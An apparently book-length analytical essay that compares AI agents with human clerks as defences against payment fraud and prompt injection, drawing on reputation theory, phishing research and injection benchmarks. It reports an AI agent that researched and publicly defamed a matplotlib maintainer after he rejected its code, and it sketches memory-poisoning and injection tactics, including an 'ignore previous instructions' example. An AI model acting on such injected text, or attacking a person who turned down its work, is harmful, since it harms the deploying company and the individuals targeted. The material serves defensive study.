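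Even a genuine commitment to keeping the law helps only if the agent can see that something is wrong. A model with that commitment might refuse an injected instruction to send the whole customer database to an unknown address, whoever appeared to have given it. But attackers can choose requests that look innocent. The restructuring email asked for an employee's name and address, supposedly for a compliance system. Changing a supplier's bank details is also a routine and lawful task, and an agent or an honest clerk who believes the email requesting it is genuine can make the change without acting dishonestly.

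A commitment to checking would be more useful here than a commitment to honesty. A conscientious clerk may refuse to change any bank details until she has spoken to the supplier herself, even if she suspects nothing and the sender says a colleague has already phoned. A developer could try to train the same habit into a model. The fraudster's claim that the change had been confirmed by phone would then make no difference, provided the agent could make the call and the injection had not already replaced its task.

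## Reputation

Even if her employer never found out, the clerk would not want colleagues and suppliers to know her as the person who paid a thief. Reputation is information about someone's past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with that person again, and on what terms. Punishment requires someone with authority, such as an employer who can dismiss the clerk or a court that can fine her, but anyone who has heard the story and has a choice can act on her reputation. Another company can decline to hire her, and a supplier can ask to speak to somebody else, even if neither wants to punish her.

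The value of a good reputation can be measured in money. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his usual name. Sellers know this and try to protect their reputations. After an accidental mix-up, one eBay seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the item had cost and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

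### When a good name is worth keeping

Game theorists study this with a repeated game. Suppose two firms trade every month, and each month either can deal honestly or cheat. The condition for honesty uses three payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a firm that cheats an honest partner.
- R, the reward, goes to each firm when both are honest.
- P goes to each firm when both cheat, which is what remains once trust has gone.

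Suppose also that a firm that has been cheated once never trusts the other again. Finally, w is the weight a firm puts on next month compared with this one. It is the chance that the two firms will deal again next month, reduced if the firm cares less about later gains than immediate ones.

Cheating brings in an extra T − R once and then costs R − P in every later month. The later months have weights of w, w², w³ and so on, which add up to w ÷ (1 − w). Honesty therefore pays when (R − P) × w ÷ (1 − w) is at least T − R, which rearranges to:

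w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At w = 0.9, the later months together count nine times as much as the present one, so a cheat gains 2 now and loses 18 later. At w = 0.2, they count a quarter as much, so the cheat gains 2 and loses 0.5. The clerk with twenty years of work ahead of her is roughly in the first position, while a colleague who retires abroad on Friday is closer to the second.

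An instance that ends with its task has no next month, so w = 0, later losses add up to nothing, and the condition w ≥ 0.5 fails. Changing the payoffs doesn't help as long as cheating has a higher short-run payoff than honesty, because the threshold then stays above zero. The instance may still behave well, since its training may have left it with no tendency to seek the temptation payoff, but concern for its future dealings can't be the reason. An agent that runs for months or keeps notes between sessions could have a weight above zero if the people it deals with can recognise it the next time.

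### Names that cost nothing to change

Even among people, a cheat who can change names can escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects cooperation online. A large group of players meet in random pairs, and everyone can see the full history of every name. In each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1 and P = 0, which again gives a threshold of 0.5, so cooperation requires at least an even chance that a player will still be there next time.

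If players cannot change names, a simple rule keeps nearly everyone honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule last time, and cooperate with everyone else. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat and then return under a new name, and the others will cooperate with the apparent newcomer.

Treating newcomers badly makes an old name worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and give examples from the early internet. People who traded cards for the game Magic expected a trader without a reputation to send his card first and risk getting nothing back. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but post goods to an established buyer immediately. Honest newcomers are treated this way too, which lowers the average payoff. If full cooperation is worth 1 per period and a share α of the players leaves each period, the average payoff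 is 1 − α / (2 − α), or about 0.95 when a tenth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better when the group is large and people sometimes make mistakes.

An entry fee for each new name has to be high enough to deter the richest cheat, and a fee that high will keep out honest people with less money. The same would be true of agents. A £50 fee to register an agent wouldn't deter someone hoping to divert a £20,000 payment, but it might deter a hobbyist.

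Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym for each setting, and they explain the cryptography by analogy with a sealed envelope. A woman writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that she has not had a pseudonym before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She then has a certified pseudonym that nobody, including the intermediary, can trace to her, and she cannot get a second one. With agents, the limit would have to apply to the people who run them, because a program can be copied and restarted as often as its owner likes.

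### Whose name an agent carries

If the accounts agent pays a fraudster, suppliers and other companies that hear about it could hold the mistake against any of four parties.

| Record kept on | What others could learn from it | Who stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Very little, since it has finished running | Nobody |
| The model version | How copies of the model tend to behave | The developer, through lost sales |
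| The deployer | How well the company sets up and supervises its agents | The company |
| The developer | How carefully it trains and tests its models | The developer |

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action to a responsible human, much as banks must establish who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that a consequence reaches the agent whose conduct it is meant to change. Their example, set in 2030, shows how hard thick identity is to establish. A householder lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises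 the agent that approved the route.

Friedman and Resnick distinguish reputation as a signal of someone's underlying skill from reputation as a motive to behave well. The signal can be better for copies of an AI model than for people. An employer learns nothing about one clerk's honesty from another's, but ten thousand correct payments by copies of a model are good evidence about the next routine payment. They are much poorer evidence about how a copy will respond to a fraudulent email worded in a way that none of those copies encountered. The shared record gives a copy very little motive to behave well, because a copy that has finished its task gains nothing when customers trust the others. The record would matter to a copy only if it had goals that extended beyond its own task.

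When a developer replaces a model with its successor, customers have to decide whether the old record still counts. If it does, they may trust the new model because of work its predecessor did. Friedman and Resnick mention a similar problem in research on traded business names, where a less skilled owner can buy a good name, which makes names less informative but not worthless. If customers ignore the old record, every release makes the agent a newcomer again. The developer also chooses the name, and has an interest in keeping one that customers trust and retiring one that they don't.

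Reputation is also harder to assign to a model that serves many employers, because its behaviour depends on more than the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) attributes an agent's behaviour to several sources, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt, the text the model generates, and the output of tools and other agents. Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference, as it did in Garra's market. A failure at a company that wrote careless instructions may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave at a careful one. An employer can telephone a clerk's previous employer for a reference, but companies that have had trouble with an agent may prefer not to disclose it.

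### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An agent whose operator is anonymous is even harder to restrain through reputation. A well-documented case arose in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Because it received so many poor contributions written with AI, the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it.

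In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a blog post attacking his character. The post called him insecure and prejudiced and included invented details. The agent linked to it in the project's discussion of the code. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that Shambaugh later said the task had been set aside for new programmers and the code was not good enough to accept from anyone.

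Nobody could tell at first who was responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch it off. Shambaugh thought it had acted without instructions. Its account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. Willison (2026) agreed that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but pointed out that it is also trivial for an owner to prompt one to do it.

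The agent published an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of online commenters took its side. In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his claim that he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He had given the agent a personality file that told it not to back down and called it a "scientific programming God". He had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He left it running for six days after the attack. By 21 February its profile said it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator had deleted the machine it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About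 AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

Publicity may have helped end the episode, although Shambaugh also asked the operator directly to shut the agent down. Shambaugh had much more to lose than the operator did. He writes under his own name, and he worried that a future employer's AI system might find the post and report that he was prejudiced. On The Shamblog, he called the agent "ephemeral, editable", and its operator could start another under a new name. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, has an entry on the case, but a maintainer who receives code from a new account has no way to link that account to the entry. If each operator had a single certified pseudonym, matplotlib could have refused this operator's next agent without learning who he was.

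### Registries and scores

Several proposals would give agents lasting names. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests attaching an identifier to each instance, so that people who deal with it can look up information about the system and investigators know whom to contact after an incident. Arbel and colleagues think this kind of scheme could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. They propose that agents run companies with identifiable human owners and a digital certificate on every action.

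Other schemes record how well an agent has behaved. In August 2025 a group of developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single party controls). It went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. The standard sets up three registries: one gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, another lets clients post scores for agents they have used, and the third holds the results of independent checks on an agent's work. Anyone can register a new agent, so the names are what Friedman and Resnick call "cheap pseudonyms". The designers also warn that someone could invent clients to praise a fake agent.

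Reputation scores mainly affect what other people do. A client may choose the agent with the better record, and an operator who loses business may rewrite the agent's instructions or change the model. The agent's conduct changes only if the score reaches it through training or the text it reads. That can happen with an agent that runs for a long time, as Garra's pricing agents did. An accounts agent that handles one email would at most see the score as a line in its prompt, alongside whatever the fraudster had written.

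A good record makes a hijacked agent more dangerous, because clients, and other agents that filter by score, continue to trust it. For example, an agent that has made 5,000 correct payments may be hijacked by an injection in an email it reads. Its identifier and certificate remain valid, since they show which agent is acting, not whether an attacker has changed its task. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer agents with excellent records. Human fraudsters exploit trust in the same way when they write from a real supplier's stolen email account.

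It is hard to say how the record should change after the theft. Lowering the score penalises an operator who may have done nothing wrong and may already have fixed the weakness. But forgiving every hijack would be worse, because dishonest operators could then blame every theft on an injection. Friedman and Resnick similarly conclude that honest players who press the wrong key must still face the consequences, because otherwise cheats would misbehave and claim to have made a mistake. A marketplace that marks down every agent involved in a theft gives operators a reason to prevent hijacks, but also a reason to register again under a new name.

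### The good names of developers and deployers

Whether an agent instance cares about its reputation may not matter much if the company behind it has one to protect. A developer that hopes to sell models for decades places a weight on the future close to 1, far above the threshold in the repeated game. It cannot easily change its name, and news of a single embarrassing failure can reach customers everywhere. The same is true of a large deployer such as a bank.

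The matplotlib affair included an example of reputation holding people accountable. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh called this the correct feedback mechanism, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their trust. The AI tool had no part in that exchange, which began only after the invented quotations had been published.

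The argument that reputation restrains companies needs stronger evidence that markets punish security failures. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti et al., 2006) examined the share prices of companies that had exposed personal data. Prices fell by roughly half a percent around the announcement, but the effect lost statistical significance within days. Breaches were less familiar then, and investors may react differently now. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares fell steeply, yet that autumn it reported 97% gross retention, meaning very few customers had left. That was an accident rather than an attack, and changing security suppliers is slow and expensive, as changing the model behind a working agent can be. Small penalties like these give a company some reason to take care, but they may not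 outweigh the advantage of releasing a product early or giving an agent broad access.

A company's concern for its reputation also has its effect before the agent needs restraining. A firm that worries about its reputation may test its agent thoroughly and block transfers to unverified accounts, but when the fraudster's email arrives on Friday afternoon, only the safeguards already in place can help. The clerk's concern for her own reputation still influences her as she reads the email.

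Outsiders also have to hear about the failure. Baltimore's loss became public because the city's inspector general reported it. A private company that pays a fake supplier can often absorb the loss and say nothing, and then neither its reputation nor the developer's suffers.

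## Suspicion learned from experience

The clerk may ring the supplier because she fears blame and cares about her reputation, but mostly when something about the email bothers her. She may notice that the bookkeeper has never been in a hurry before, or that the wording resembles last spring's false email. Such suspicion comes largely from experience, and an agent without that experience might accept a request she would have found odd.

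### How people notice that a request is wrong

Schneier and Barath Raghavan, another security researcher, describe where such suspicion comes from in a January 2026 essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. No sensible worker would do it, and they attribute this to three layers of defence.

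People's suspicion draws on instinct, social learning and job training. Instinct lets people judge tone, motive and risk from very little information, and makes them take special care over losses that are large or irreversible. Social learning includes remembering who has helped and who has cheated. Job training teaches procedures, approvals and where to send an unusual request. A clerk handling a bookkeeper's request to change bank details uses all three. A new bank account feels riskier to her than a new postal address, she knows how this bookkeeper behaves, and her training tells her to ring the number on file.

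Schneier and Raghavan add that people have an "interruption reflex" that makes them pause and think again when something feels off. The clerk may approve forty invoices without much thought, then stop at the forty-first because the bank details have changed. Without that reflex, she would treat the change as routine.

Con artists know these defences and work around them, often slowly. During the Depression, teams of swindlers built fake businesses to draw in a victim, and online fraudsters now spend a long time winning trust before they ask for money. One caller who posed as a police officer talked restaurant managers into strip-searching their staff.

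### Whether experience protects people

Experience seems to help people resist phishing in simulations. In *Who Falls for Phish?*, Sheng, Holbrook and colleagues (2010) had 1,001 people role-play working through an inbox. Participants aged 18 to 25 were the most easily fooled, partly because they had spent fewer years online and seen less training material. Anti-phishing lessons cut the tendency to enter information on false sites by 40%, although some also made people slightly less willing to click on genuine links.

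Training helps much less in real workplaces. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for an email. Training shown straight after a click lowered later failure rates by less than two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

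*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after clicking a phishing link became more likely to fall for later phishing emails, perhaps because the page gave them false confidence.

These trials tested lessons, which are a poor substitute for having been tricked or for knowing how a particular bookkeeper behaves. Evidence from actual victims is hard to interpret, because whatever made them vulnerable may still be there, and fraudsters trade lists of past victims. So experience probably protects the clerk best against requests that break a pattern she knows well, and much less against a new kind of email that looks like ordinary office business.

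### Are models more gullible?

Schneier and Raghavan claim that current language models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency that would not fool a child of eight or nine. They mention a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. They blame the way developers train models. Models are trained to give an answer, so they tend to act where a worker would say "let me ask my boss". They are also trained to please, and on typical cases rather than the rare hostile ones.

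The essay cites no experiment that put the same deceptive messages to people and to models. Schneier co-authored a study that came close, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent phishing emails to 101 people. Recipients of generic phishing emails clicked 12% of the time, and recipients of emails personalised by an AI system clicked 54% of the time. The researchers also asked models to judge the intention behind emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms.

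By that measure, a model now two years old was less gullible than people. But the researchers had asked it to look for deception, which made its job easier than that of an agent paying invoices without such a prompt. Schneier and Raghavan describe the same gap in a restaurant. When asked whether a worker should give a customer all the money, a chatbot will say no, but a model running the drive-through window might do it. People have this weakness too, and many employees who could pass a phishing quiz click on a bad link during a busy afternoon. A fair comparison would give clerks and agents the same week's work with the same false emails mixed in. Models in January 2026 may have been far more gullible than people, but nobody had shown it with such a test.

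### Training on attacks

A developer can give a model something like experience by attacking it during training. Professional testers, known as red teamers, used to write most of the attacks by hand. Developers increasingly use another model to produce them. OpenAI calls its version GPT-Red, and the process has four steps:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as getting an agent to follow fraudulent payment instructions or to switch off two-factor authentication, the second check on a login.
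2. It sends a prompt, observes how the target model responds, and revises the prompt, much as a human tester would, according to OpenAI.
3. Training rewards the attacker for attacks that work. It trains a varied group of defending models at the same time, so each side keeps facing a stronger opponent. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI's name for this method, "self-play reinforcement learning".
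4. OpenAI builds the attacks into the training of the models it sells. It adjusts them to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks, since a model that refused every email would be safe and useless.

OpenAI says it used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest runs of this type. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on its hardest test of direct injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the developer or deployer. The accounts agent faces indirect injection, through the emails it reads. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect attacks in its tests fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

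This training resembles a very long series of phishing drills. It exposes a model to more attempted frauds than any clerk will meet in her career. Unlike the hospital's training, it produces large improvements, at least on the developer's own tests.

The model learns general patterns of attack, but not the habits of a particular supplier's bookkeeper, which are the clerk's best clue. It also stops learning when the developer releases it, so an attempted fraud in the accounts office on Monday doesn't make it warier on Tuesday. And what it has learned may protect it against a narrower range of attacks than the scores suggest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the smaller GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests, with attacks succeeding 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A different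 set of attacks, from the security company Gray Swan, reversed the order, succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

### Warnings and notes

The company that deploys an agent usually can't retrain it, but it can write a warning into the prompt. Anthropic tested the effect of such warnings and reported the results in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without warnings, the model refused 79% of harmful requests, such as writing malware, in Anthropic's coding tool. The refusal rate rose to 99% when Anthropic added instructions to the prompt and, with each file the model opened, a reminder to consider whether the file was malicious. The model also completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks, 92% instead of 89%, so the warnings didn't make it suspicious of everything.

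A reminder attached to every file has an advantage over a poster in the accounts office, which staff stop noticing after a week. But in the test the malicious requests came from the user, whereas a hijacked agent's user is honest. A warning is also only as specific as its author makes it. "Watch out for changes of bank details" is useful advice, but many fraudulent emails may already counter it by explaining why this particular change is safe.

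An agent's memory comes closer to the clerk's experience. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and the software adds the relevant ones to the prompt when a new instance starts. The accounts agent's notes might record that this bookkeeper always telephones, or that a false request arrived in March. An instance that opens the fraudster's email could see from the notes that another instance had received an identical one an hour earlier. The company would keep these notes, whereas it loses a clerk's knowledge when the clerk retires.

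Notes help only if an instance recognised the earlier fraud, and an attacker may be able to write them. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that malicious content could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that affected later conversations. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues corrupted less than 0.1% of the records that several agents consulted, and more than 80% of their attacks succeeded.

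A fraudster could send the accounts agent a harmless-looking email in April, saying that the supplier has a new bookkeeper with a new telephone number. The agent notes this. When the request to change banks arrives in May, it matches the notes, and so does the number the agent calls to check. A patient con artist can plant false information in a person's memory in the same way, as Baltimore's did in the city's supplier file. But a clerk who feels uneasy in May may remember that the new bookkeeper introduced herself by email and has never spoken on the phone, while an agent reading a bare note can't tell who supplied the information unless the system records the source. A false note can also reach every instance of the agent at once. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a guide by the blogger manveerc, recommends running each task in isolation with no shared state, so that a compromised session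 can't affect others, though this also prevents one session from warning the next.

### A hundred first attempts

Fraudsters rarely stop at one email. If the clerk catches four false requests in a month, she will look hard at the fifth, and she will probably have told the rest of the office. An AI instance that doesn't remember the first four will be no more suspicious of the fifth.

The effect on the attacker's chances is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

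1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that resists 99% of attacks has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of falling for at least one in a hundred. With 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

Now suppose the clerk also starts at 1%, but each attempt makes her more careful and halves her chance of being fooled, to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. These chances add up to 2%, so the fraudster's total chance of success stays below 2% however often he tries. If her chance of being fooled stayed at 1%, his total chance would approach 100% as he kept trying.

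The contrast overstates people's advantage in one respect. A fraudster can write once to one clerk at each of a hundred companies, none of whom has dealt with him before. If each clerk has a 1% chance of being fooled, he again has a 63% chance of fooling at least one. People have the advantage only when the same person receives the repeated attempts or when people warn each other. Warnings can spread quickly. Lain and colleagues found that employees who had a button for reporting suspicious emails could collectively alert the company to new phishing campaigns.

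### Why measured rates level off

In February 2026 Anthropic tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 while the model operated a computer through its screen. *The Prompt Injection Problem* reports that, with all safeguards on, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% with "unbounded attempts". The system card gives the same percentages but a limit of 200 attempts. The blog post also warns that an agent that does 50 tasks a day would be compromised about four times daily. That would be true only if every task contained an attack as effective as those in the test.

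The formula gives a very different answer for 200 attempts. At 8% each, the chance of at least one success is above 99.99%. The measured figure was 50%. Other tests show the same gap:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
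| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use with safeguards | 8.0% | 200 | over 99.99% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Sol and Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, released in July 2026.

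The measured rates fall short because the attempts aren't independent. Each test consists of several scenarios, such as an agent reading a particular inbox with a particular task, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker has a 16% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, for an average of 8%. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the vulnerable half and failed in the rest, for a total of 50%. Sonnet 4.6's real scenarios surely didn't split so evenly, but this example reproduces both of its measured rates.

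Opus 5's results show the pattern directly. In the computer-use test without safeguards, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If they had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

A plateau below 100% is therefore little reassurance to a company that runs one agent on one task all year. The company doesn't know whether its accounts office resembles the one scenario where attacks succeeded or the 13 where they failed. If it resembles the first, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed, and at 7.5% per attempt has an even chance of doing so within nine emails. The percentages are also rough because there are so few scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse over 200 attempts with safeguards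 (50.0%) than without them (42.9%), a difference of about one scenario if that test also had 14.

### Stronger attackers

The newer Gray Swan benchmark allows some comparison between developers. It grew out of a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes, reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). According to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and no model withstood them all. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a new set of 28 scenarios. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

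| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures and has an interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It also warns that scores against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

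Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for that point. In it, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injections and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers tailored attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences included models retrained to ignore injected instructions, filters that screen incoming text, and prompts that repeat the user's instruction after the untrusted material. A warning in the accounts agent's prompt is similar to the last of these, and an attacker who can guess its wording can write an injection that gets past it.

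The same model can look safe or vulnerable depending on who attacks it. In February, Anthropic's own adaptive attacker succeeded in 0.24% of its attempts on Sonnet 4.6 in a web browser without safeguards. In a later test, also without safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in a browser succeeded 50.7% of the time, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's May system card for Opus 4.8. The tests differed in their scenarios as well as their attacks, but a 200-fold difference means no single number can describe how easily a model is fooled. Phishing rates among people also vary, though less widely, from 2% to 31% within one hospital system.

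Laboratory attackers also have advantages that a fraudster lacks. Anthropic points out that they can refine their attacks against the test scenarios themselves, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. So a company can keep count of suspicious emails even if its agent's instances can't. But a fraudster can practise on a copy of the agent's model, which he can't do with a human clerk. Anyone can subscribe to the model, set up an imitation of the accounts office, and try a thousand emails on it without alerting the company, which then sees only the email that worked.

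Defences have still improved. In June, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) described an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to trick it. If each attempt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, all 6,000 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the true chance was probably lower. Willison thought training against injections was making them much harder, but he still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

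Schneier revised his view somewhat in July. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he maintained that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but wrote that developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to did not prove the general claim, and that a model that kept instructions and data in separate channels might not be vulnerable.

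Opus 5's most striking result came from browser tests, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when Anthropic added two safeguards: probes that inspect what the agent reads for injected instructions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the result with safeguards as a possible solution. The probes do for the agent roughly what the interruption reflex does for a person, but they work from outside it and stop only the attacks they detect. OpenAI is sceptical about such filters. It says well-developed attacks usually get past them, because spotting a deceptive email is as hard as spotting a lie and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

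### One lesson for every copy

There is a strong case that agents will end up better protected than people. When the clerk learns to distrust a certain kind of email, her colleagues learn it only if she tells them and they listen. The hospital system trained thousands of employees and gained less than two percentage points. Training a new model to distrust such emails reaches every copy at once, including copies at companies that have never received one. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some support to OpenAI's expectation that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does.

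Copies of a model share its weaknesses as well as its lessons. If an email fools 5% of people, it will fool about five of a hundred clerks. But if a hundred companies use the same model with similar instructions, an email that exploits a flaw in that model may succeed at most of them, and an email that doesn't will succeed at almost none. The average loss might be lower than with people, but many companies would suffer losses at once. Anthropic similarly observes that a malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a target. The developer's correction also reaches every copy, but only after the first losses.

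Even an agent that perfectly resisted prompt injection would lack the clerk's knowledge. A polite email about a new bank account needn't contain any hidden instruction, so a well-trained model may find nothing in the text to detect. The clerk may still hesitate because she knows the bookkeeper, but an agent would need a reliable record of past dealings or someone to ask.

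## Asking a colleague before acting

Consultation means seeking another person's judgement before acting. If a clerk receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details, mentioning it to a colleague can protect her in three ways. The delay gives her time to think again. The colleague may have information she lacks, such as something the supplier told him on Monday. He also hasn't just read a friendly email with the right logo and invoice number, so he may find it odd that a supplier would change banks two days before a payment.

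She doesn't always get all three. A colleague who has never heard of the supplier can offer a fresh view but no facts, and one who has read the same email may offer neither.

### Nurses and a telephoned overdose

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on whether nurses would follow a dangerous order. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of Astroten from the medicine cabinet. Astroten was an invented drug, and the pills were harmless, but the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock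 list.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one questioned who Dr Smith was. In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who had complied said they had not noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. When the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

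Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, with a very different result.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses telephoned | 22 | 18 |
| Caller | A doctor none of them had met | Used the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which they had never seen | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | The trial ended if a nurse began to contact one | Nurses could consult them freely |
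| Prepared to give the overdose | 21 (95%) | 2 (11%) |

JoVE, a publisher of teaching material on experiments, credits the drop in compliance to the nurses' opportunity to discuss the order with others. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their design can't isolate the effect of discussion. They also used a familiar drug, Valium, and a nurse who knows it can tell that a dose is dangerous without asking anyone. The doctor's name was familiar too, which could have made the order more believable or the doctor easier to question. The samples in both experiments were small. In Hofling's experiment, hardly any nurse went to look for advice, and the observer stopped the trial before a nurse could hear any, so it doesn't show what a colleague's advice would have done.

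A more recent study suggests that having colleagues nearby is not always enough to stop people from following an incorrect order. In 2020, Delaloye and colleagues had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated child in an emergency, while a senior doctor working with the researchers gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it. Simply Psychology reports that teams were more likely to follow the order when their members challenged one another poorly and when the senior doctor behaved more hierarchically.

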